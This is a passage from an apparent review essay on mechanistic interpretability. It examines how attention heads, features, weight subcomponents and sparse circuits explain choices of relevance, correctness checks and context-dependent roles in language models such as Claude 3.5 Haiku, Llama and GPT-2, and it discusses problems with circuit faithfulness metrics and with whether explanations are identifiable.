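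However, the head multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and doesn't decide what is relevant. "Relevant" is only the researchers' summary of what the marks have in common. The evidence of separate features suggests that there is no general relevance detector earlier in the network either. One group of components could mark the right option in a quiz, another could mark the next speaker in a dialogue, and the key matrix could combine their results. Each group would then perform a smaller task than the whole model, as Dennett's procedure for discharging a homunculus requires.

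On this view, the label stands in for mechanisms that researchers still have to describe. Luger and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their experiments do not show what produces the marks. The label can help explain behaviour only if researchers can trace at least some marks to simpler operations, and the most likely candidate is a comparison between two features.

### Marks as stored matches

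Llama-70B, an open model, makes a comparison of this kind. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave it lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by a request to find the fruit. The model processes text from left to right, so when the request comes last, it cannot have already marked "Peach" as the answer and has to find the match at the end.

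To find the fruit in a list, the model uses what the researchers call filter heads, which make up less than 2 per cent of its attention heads. At the last position, their queries encode the condition "is this a fruit?", while their keys encode what kind of thing each item is. When the researchers copied these queries into a prompt for finding a vehicle in a different list, the model chose the fruit from the new list in 86 per cent of cases. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, it chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of cases. Disabling 79 filter heads reduced accuracy to 22.5 per cent on questions the model had answered correctly, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6 per cent.

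The same heads could pick out an actor from a list of people almost as well as a fruit from a list of objects. They were almost useless for finding a rhyme for a given word, so they match by meaning rather than selecting whatever someone asks for. This failure makes the account more credible because it shows that the heads have a specific, limited ability.

If the question comes before the list, the model mainly uses another method. It can evaluate each item as it reads it, and it appears to store the result at the item as a flag that means roughly "this one matches". When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' vectors with vectors from neutral text with no question, accuracy fell to 46 per cent if the question came first but stayed at 96 per cent if it came last.

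They also set the flag on an item that did not fit the question in the prompt. To do this, they replaced each item's vectors with vectors recorded under a different question, choosing the questions so that only one item had matched the question its vectors came from. The model consistently chose that item. The flag therefore seems to record that an item matched, but not what it matched.

Such a flag behaves much like a "correct answer" feature, so it is plausible that the mark on "1945" also stores the result of an earlier comparison. This is an inference from one model to another. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not trace how Llama-70B computes the flag either, so the model might not use the same comparison for it as the filter heads do.

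A LessWrong post, *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, objects to the multiple-choice mechanism on the grounds that no option can be marked as correct before the model has read the question. Even when the question comes first, an option's correctness may depend on later text. If someone asks which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, the first hand is neither right nor wrong until the second one appears. In three tests with models from the Llama 3 family, nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer whether the question or the options came first, which suggests that the models were not relying mainly on "correct answer" features.

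The objection refutes the claim that these features explain every multiple-choice answer. It is weaker against the claim that they explain the answer "B", because Claude processed the question before the options. The post concedes that a circuit with "correct answer" features might use the same heads as one without them. The Llama-70B results show how this could happen, since the filter heads remain partly active when the question comes first. A list of the heads that contribute to an answer does not show whether their keys carry a stored flag or the item's meaning.

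### Checking a property without computing the answer

Kamath and colleagues came closer to explaining how a model judges correctness when they studied yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

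In the yellow case, the researchers traced "Yes" back to "correct answer" features and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the red case, they traced "No" back to features for false statements and then to a feature for discordant statements. Both routes led back to the word "banana", where the active features, some of them generic noun features, did not explain why the routes differed. But the routes ran through different attention heads, which the researchers named concordance heads and discordance heads. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

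| Statement | Query feature (stated answer) | Key feature (earlier word or number) | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | yellow | banana | raises it | lowers it |
| A banana is red | red | banana | lowers it | raises it |
| 18 + 5 = 23 | numbers 5 apart | 5 | raises it | lowers it |
| 18 + 6 = 23 | numbers 5 apart | 6 | lowers it | raises it |

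Someone with a list of which colours go with which objects could do the first check without naming the colour of a banana. For the sums, the query feature at "23" responds to numbers 5 apart, such as 18 and 23, and the heads compare this interval with the second number. Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computes 23 or 24. Recognising that 18 and 23 are 5 apart is still arithmetic, so the feature needs its own explanation, but this is a much narrower ability than telling true statements from false ones.

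The heads' weights support this interpretation without relying on feature labels. Suppose the same direction $v$ is present at both positions, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ only rescales it by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. Its contribution to the score is then

$$v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

so a positive eigenvalue raises the score when the two positions agree, and a negative one lowers it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues were skewed towards positive values in the concordance heads and towards negative values in the discordance heads.

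The researchers also intervened on the query side of both kinds of head in the yellow case, turning up one "red" feature and turning down one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head was enough to reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 just because the answer is far too large.

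The comparison passes the test of plain operations, given the features that enter it. The OV circuits are less clear. The concordance heads turn features at "banana" into "plausible property" features, and the discordance heads turn them into "discordant statement" features, but Kamath and colleagues do not know exactly which inputs the OV circuits use. Each kind of head may simply write much the same output whenever it attends to a noun. Attention alone would then determine the decision, and the OV circuits would need only the generic noun features as input. If instead the output depends on which property the head has checked, a substantial part of the mechanism is still unexplained. Kamath and colleagues also do not know how many kinds of property the heads can check.

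Even a complete account of the comparison would not explain how the model chooses what to compare. Suppose the question were whether the colour of the strawberry beside the banana is yellow. "Yellow" and "banana" would match as well as before, but the right answer is "No". To answer correctly, the model has to compare "yellow" with the strawberry and disregard the banana. The original question contained only one object, so it could not test how the model makes this choice.

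### When a match is mistaken for correctness

A component that only compares two things should fail when they agree but are both wrong. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures in four small open models that had to judge worked solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Certain attention heads, which the researchers call consistency heads, attended strongly from the digits of the final answer to those of the sum when the two matched.

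Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the smallest general-purpose model tested, judged pairs of solutions, one sound and one faulty. When the faulty solution had a wrong number in either the equation or the final answer, but not both, the model judged about 60 per cent of the pairs correctly. When the same wrong number appeared in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", it judged about 12 per cent correctly and usually accepted the error. Its accuracy rose sharply when the researchers replaced the activity of six consistency heads with activity from a prompt in which the two numbers disagreed.

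Yet all four models could do the sums themselves without mistakes. The correct result could be read only from the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Adding activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1 made the model catch far more of the consistent errors.

These failures are good evidence that the consistency heads contain no homunculus, because a component that could recognise correct answers would reject 5 + 8 = 16 however often the solution repeated it. The heads in Claude do more than compare digits, since they distinguish 18 + 5 from 18 + 6 when the stated result is the same. False statements whose features match, such as the one about the strawberry, would be an equally revealing test of these heads.

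### How far back the explanations reach

The consistency heads come closest to ending the regress, because whether two digits are the same depends only on the tokens the model receives. But their function is very limited, since they do not establish whether a sum is right, and which two numbers need comparing does not change from one solution to the next. Researchers know less about what supplies an explained component's inputs when its function is closer to judging relevance or correctness.

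Filter heads are an intermediate case. The comparison they make is simple, and it fits the finding of Lee and colleagues that attention scores are high when features in the query and the key align in a small, interpretable part of the space they share. But the query must already contain the condition "is this a fruit?", so earlier components must have picked that condition out of the prompt, and an explanation of the comparison doesn't cover that step. For bananas, the explanation also relies on associations between objects and colours that the model learned in training. An explanation can reasonably stop at stored associations, since looking one up requires no judgement of relevance, but something must still select which one to look up.

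Nobody has shown that the regress ends for the question about World War II. It would end if the inputs hidden by the error nodes were features for events and dates, and the model combined them by a fixed comparison. If those inputs included another feature for "the option that fits the question", researchers would have to explain that feature too.

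## Components that do different things in different contexts

An explanation that traces a model's answer back through several components depends on each one doing what its label describes. A component labelled for what it does on one prompt may do something else on other text, and the explanation must then also account for that change.

### One head with three jobs

Luger and colleagues describe a clear case in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had identified an attention head there that helps the model track line length. At each line break, the head attends to the previous line break and computes the width of the line, with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer. On a broader range of text, the researchers saw the same head link the two parts of split years such as 1776, attending from "776" back to "1". It also links the parts of long words, for example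 attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviours could still be a single job that looks different on different tokens. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for pairs of tokens where it had a large effect, and found the few directions along which each set varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things. But they treat the method as a source of hypotheses, because the directions that vary most need not be the ones that affect attention.

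The rest of the network can distinguish the three jobs because a head can write the results of different jobs along different directions. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

Each job is easy to explain on a single example. When the head processes a year, the main term in its attention score pairs a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow. This suggests that the head links the two tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, since the model splits all of them this way. But when the researchers substituted one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the lists of feature pairs had shown this limit. A fully correct explanation of what the head does with 1776 could therefore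 still give the wrong prediction for 1990.

### Attending to the city that doesn't belong

A head in the middle layers of the same model attends mostly between place names, with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In one of Luger and colleagues' own examples, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They also generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others.

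The head's QK circuit suppresses attention from each country to its own cities. This is simpler than finding the odd one out, which would require a judgement about the whole list. The researchers subtracted the averages and then measured the cosine similarity between each country's query and each city's key, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are slightly similar, at 0.17, so the head's matrices turn an association into suppression.

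To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the four cities in the named country each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. The softmax then gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. If the sentence names the foreign city's country instead, that city scores −2 and the other four score 0, so its weight falls to 0.03 and each of theirs rises to 0.24. A fixed rule about pairs therefore favours different cities in different sentences.

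On ordinary text, the head was harder to interpret. In an article about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87, because an earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. For the 51 other African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. The head's attention depended on information that the earlier head had stored at "a", which can't be inferred from the word itself.

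These results support the suppression rule, but the researchers doubt that it describes everything the head does. The head was also active on some texts that are not about places, and on others that mention places from only one region, with no odd one out. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. Their account passes the third of the four tests, success in new contexts, on sentences built to isolate the mechanism. It does not yet predict when the head will do something else.

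### Does "in this context" beg the question?

One response is to give a component a separate role for each context. The line-width head would measure lines at line breaks, join years within dates and join fragments within long words. The philosopher Daniel Burnston defended such descriptions for brain areas in 2016. His view, contextualism, holds that an area's function can differ between contexts and that researchers can still assign functions to areas. Extending this view to attention heads is an inference.

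A description of what a component does can mention context without being circular. When two switches control a staircase light, pressing the lower one turns the light on or off depending on the position of the upper one, and the wiring diagram explains exactly how. The description would be circular if it said that the switch turns the light on whenever someone needs light. Likewise, "this head joins two tokens when they belong together" does not explain the difficult part, which is how the network detects that they belong together.

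The line-width head gets its context from its own inputs. A line break and "776" produce different queries, and the same matrices compare each query with the available keys. The head's operation never changes, even though its three effects deserve different names. The head that suppresses matching places receives part of its context through an earlier head, so the explanation has to include that head too. The answer-selection head is harder to explain because it depends on marks of relevance whose origin nobody has traced.

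A component's role can also vary because later components use its output in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Its features for "4 + 5" push the model towards outputting "9", as they would in a simple sum, but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which represent the type of expression, appear to favour this second use. The features for "4 + 5" do the same thing in both cases, so the features for the type of expression must explain the difference.

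### What was active and what becomes active when

A prompt-specific account, such as one of Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs, lists the components that contributed to the output on one text. An input-general account gives a rule for when a component contributes, including on texts that nobody has examined yet.

Context-sensitivity concerns what changes from one text to another, so explaining it requires an account that holds across inputs. A thousand attribution graphs might show that one group of features is active on questions about wars and another on recipes, without showing what activates each group. Any pattern someone found in the graphs would be a new hypothesis that needed testing, as the years after 1986 show.

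Even when a component has a very stable role, its effect in each context still has to be explained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one active feature represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Researchers found the same feature active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

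This is good evidence that some components keep one role in very different contexts. But a journal reference contains no explicit instruction to add. The model must somehow select addition, and these two numbers, before the feature can be useful. The researchers left how it does this to future work. The more constant a component's role is, the more of the context-sensitivity must come from whatever activates it.

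### Disputes over the right units

Whether a role looks constant also depends on how researchers divide up the network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of basic features. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions found by the first. Many features of a large autoencoder were combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not basic. Another method, which they call stitching, showed that the lists were also incomplete. They suggest either finding another way to identify basic units or choosing the size of autoencoder that suits the task.

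A larger list of features can make roles look more constant just by splitting them among more features. Where a small autoencoder has one feature with a varied role, a large one may have five, each covering a narrower range of contexts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every text in the training data gets its own feature. Each feature would then have a perfectly constant role, but the list would amount to a record of the data.

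Decomposing attention can also lead to the opposite mistake, splitting one behaviour into too many units. Luger and colleagues point out that methods such as Lorsa, whose units each write along a single direction, use many units to represent a behaviour such as copying a repeated word, although it may be better understood as one. This would explain why Lorsa found a head that performs induction only for the word "you". Even the right unit may be hard to describe, since the function of the answer-selection head, for example, may not reduce to a few directions.

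### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights instead of its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version of the method, which treats all the weights as one long vector and defines a mechanism as a part of this vector. Training builds a network's mechanisms by changing its weights, so the vector encodes everything the network can do. A part of the vector may involve many neurons or several dimensions, so mechanisms don't have to match the units that engineers chose.

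Bushnaq and colleagues developed the method further and applied it to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of the simplest possible matrices, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ an input $x$ contains and writes that amount along the direction $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

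Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. For every position in a text, it gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the subcomponents by masks $m_c$ and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same for any masks in the permitted range:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must be kept in full, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened or removed. Training also penalises importance, so that the model needs few subcomponents at any position. Training cannot try every combination of masks, so it uses random masks and also searches for the most damaging ones.

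The requirement that *any* combination should work is strict. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score, so the method counts both as important. The requirement also rules out a decomposition with one component per text, which would work if researchers switched off all the other components at once, but not if some of them stayed on and disturbed the output. If the requirement holds, researchers can combine the subcomponents needed for one text with those needed for another, and the combined set will still give nearly the right output on both. They could therefore use explanations of individual prompts to build one that applies across inputs.

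The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 (about 2 per cent) mattered at any one position. When the researchers made more subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost as fast as the number available. This suggests the method does not simply split roles into smaller ones.

The decomposition is less accurate than one would like. With only the subcomponents that had some importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step search for damaging masks changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 on a standard measure, but after 320 steps the divergence was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore affect the predictions greatly, and the researchers do not know how much of this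 they can tolerate before accounts of single texts can no longer be combined.

### A rule found in the weights

The method relies on a second transformer to determine when a subcomponent matters. The researchers trained it to predict each subcomponent's importance from the first model's activity. It can do this for new texts, but nobody has interpreted it. An explanation that ended with this second transformer would have a homunculus outside the model and would fail the test that the network itself must make the selection. However, the original model works without the second transformer. All its subcomponents are present for every text, and their effects depend on the input and on one another, so researchers can look in the weights for the rule that determines when each one matters.

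Bushnaq and colleagues found such a rule for one subcomponent of the queries in the model's second attention layer. It responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs, such as "seems" and "becomes". But it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is" or "there was", and not after "she" or "they". To find out why, the researchers split the attention score into pairs, much as QK attribution does, but with subcomponents of the weights in place of features:

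$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^\top R_\tau\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The middle factor is the same for all texts and depends only on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens, which enters through the matrix $R_\tau$. The formula therefore includes the effect of position, which Kamath and colleagues had to leave out. The subcomponent for verbs interacts strongly with two subcomponents of the keys. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If neither is active earlier in the text, the verb's query has little to match, and removing the verb subcomponent makes no difference.

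This rule is made of simple operations and applies in the same way to every input. It explains why a component that responds to nearly all such verbs matters for only some of them. It also explains some unhelpful behaviour. Because the rule applies whether or not the two words belong together, a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The same layer contains a query subcomponent that matters on 97 per cent of tokens. With one key subcomponent, it makes several heads attend to the last few tokens. With another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words, it makes them attend to boundaries further back. This explains why its contribution varies with context, as a contextualist description should. But some other subcomponents seem to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input points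 along $v_c$ or in the opposite direction.

These explanations cover only how the heads attend, in a model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers have made only a preliminary study of how subcomponents interact in the MLP layers, where one subcomponent's effect can depend on the others in more complicated ways.

### Models with very few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its components have fewer opportunities to take on several roles. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, and for each one removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The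 remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One model needed 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

A circuit for closing lists shows what such a small account can predict. The model should write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold, although one would naturally say that the model tracks how deeply the lists are nested.

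Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one open bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to write a single bracket by mistake. A stray open bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake, because two open brackets in 12 tokens give an average of about 0.17.

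These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues used the same reasoning to construct both kinds of misleading input, and the model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The account therefore passes the third test on inputs unlike those used to develop it, including some where the model answers incorrectly. The description "keeps track of nesting" would have wrongly predicted correct answers on those inputs.

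The account still describes what these components do in one kind of task. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and less important parts of the circuit add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. In the circuit for quotation marks, they found that only some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text.

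Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To get around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

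### Testing a rule for each weight

Circuits start from a task, so they cannot show how many of a model's components have a role that anyone could state for all texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, addressed this question for single weights in MLP layers. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs that say at which tokens the weight matters. They then tested each program $f$ by restoring the weight only where it said yes, and again only where it said no:

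$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ are the losses when the weight is present only where the program outputs yes and only where it outputs no, respectively. If these are 2.000, 2.010, 2.001 and 2.009, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. A program passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it outputs yes for at most half of all tokens. Without the last two conditions, a program that always outputs yes would pass.

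The researchers tested the programs on the text they came from, on one sample of new text, and on ten further samples where the average score had to be reliably high. They used one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, two models trained on simple stories (one sparse and one ordinary), and Pythia-70M, a small ordinary model trained on general text. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

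| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

For Pythia-70M, nearly all the apparent successes disappeared on new text, which shows how easily a description can fit the examples it came from. The sparse models did much better, and about a quarter of their most influential weights passed the strictest test. Changing the language model that writes the programs shifted the percentages by up to 30 points on a less strict measure, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

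Some of the rules are very clear. For example, one weight in the code model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seems only to detect numbers has nine incoming weights with separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. These rules specify when a weight matters, which an input-general account requires, but not what the weight does at those points.

Most of the rules concern a single token, and the longer ones rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. The programs cannot easily refer to meaning or keep track of something across a text, such as whether a string is still open. A weight might therefore follow a clear rule that the programs cannot express, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound. They also took the new samples from the same kind of text as the original, so the results do not show whether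 the rules hold in unfamiliar contexts. Rules about neighbouring tokens cannot describe how a model chooses between three dates in the question about World War II, because the model has to use words much further away and what it has learned about them.

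## Researchers' choices of behaviour, comparison and description

Before Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could count the weights that follow a rule, they had to decide what form a rule could take and how well it had to fit. Every analysis of a network needs decisions like these, and researchers base them on their own sense of what matters. An explanation can therefore rely on the researchers' sensitivity to context when it should describe the network's.

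### From a sentence about Mary and John to a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually outputs "Mary". The researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. They chose it partly because it has a simple solution, which is to find all the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

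The researchers then wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects to make the prompts. Every prompt should be followed by a name, so these prompts cannot show how the model recognises that a name should come next.

They then measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher on 99.3 per cent of the prompts, but its average probability was only 49 per cent, so much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of just 79.7 per cent for the same model on this task. Different prompts or scoring could explain the gap.

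To find out which heads matter, the researchers also made comparison prompts by filling the same templates with three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sue gave a drink to". In these prompts no name repeats, and neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. The researchers patched activity from these prompts into one path through the network at a time, starting from the output and working backwards, and looked for paths where this made the score fall sharply.

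The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which are the main ones. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name. Much of this account describes simple operations that don't require understanding the sentence. For example, the duplicate token heads also attend to repeats in sequences of random tokens.

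Researchers must also decide which heads to include in a circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the score fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over, so they added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backups. The full circuit reaches 87 per cent of the model's score, a difference of 0.46. A smaller circuit, without the backups and without some heads that push against the right answer, differs by only 0.1. Wang and colleagues still prefer the larger circuit because it usually behaves more like the model when they remove the same heads from both. But by searching for exceptions, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two scores up to 3.09 apart.

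Wang and colleagues also tested their account on a new kind of prompt. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, a second sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and a third stops before naming the person to whom John gives milk. Both names now appear twice, and the model preferred the wrong one 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent before. Adding an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary" did not raise the error rate. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates. However, the three-step procedure would discard both names and have nothing left to output, while the model still preferred "Mary" about 77 per cent of the time, so something outside the account must be helping. They acknowledge that they do not understand how the model handles these prompts.

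### What the comparison keeps constant

To measure how well the circuit works by itself, the researchers used mean ablation on everything else, replacing each component's activity with its average over the three-name prompts. The alternative, zero ablation, replaces the activity with zeros.

Suppose a head writes 5 along a direction for "a name comes next" in every sentence, and either +2 or −2 along a direction that favours one name over the other. Its average over many sentences is 5 on the first direction and 0 on the second. Mean ablation therefore removes information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next, while zero ablation removes both. Wang and colleagues intended to preserve grammatical information unrelated to the choice between names. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

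Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other ways. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activity from a single comparison prompt instead of an average, or ablated components at every word instead of only where the circuit specifies. Depending on the combination, the score, originally 87 per cent, rose above 100 per cent or fell below zero. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong one. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which tested specific connections at specific words, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

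The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the results before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 divided by 3, or 100 per cent. Taking percentages first gives 200 and 80 per cent, which average 140 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher figures for the indirect-object circuit. The results for individual prompts also varied widely, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model disagree on many prompts.

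Two methods can find different circuits in the same model without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so the algorithm is known. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. Its attention head needs each character's position, which arrives through a particular connection. Replacing the activity on that connection with activity from another text has no effect, because the positions are the same in both texts, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the connection to zero removes the positions, and the connection then seems essential. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, because only the second treats working out the positions as part of the task.

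The choice of comparison also limits what the circuit for the Mary and John sentence explains. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation to those who take this as given. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuit explains how the model picks one of two names *given* that it will output a name. A person reading the sentence has to recognise both that a name should come next and which name it should be, but the explanation covers only the second.

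A natural comparison for the question about the end of World War II would be the question about the Civil War with the same three options. This would isolate the components that respond to the event. But both prompts are quizzes, so the comparison would not show what makes the model treat the text as a quiz. Comparing the question with a story that mentions the same three dates would probably produce a different circuit.

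### Several circuits and several algorithms

Even when researchers state their comparison and score precisely, more than one explanation might satisfy both. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data can in principle determine a single value for it.

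Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

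There are so many interpretations because what a neuron computes depends on which activity levels we count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only activity above 1.5. The network doesn't contain either threshold. An interpretation also has to fit the neurons that come next, which rules out some choices, but thousands of combinations remained in this network.

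The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether it is false that both inputs are 1, then combines the results. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 if either holds. Both matched the network perfectly under interventions, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

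When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this variety is harmless. If a network has two routes that are each sufficient for the behaviour, like the name movers and their backups, two different circuits can both be correct but incomplete. The conflicting interpretations of a single circuit are more worrying, because a neuron that represents OR plays a different part in the calculation from one that represents AND.

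It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. When the researchers trained a network on up to four logic functions at once, they found fewer explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model uses its weights for far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in such models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why.

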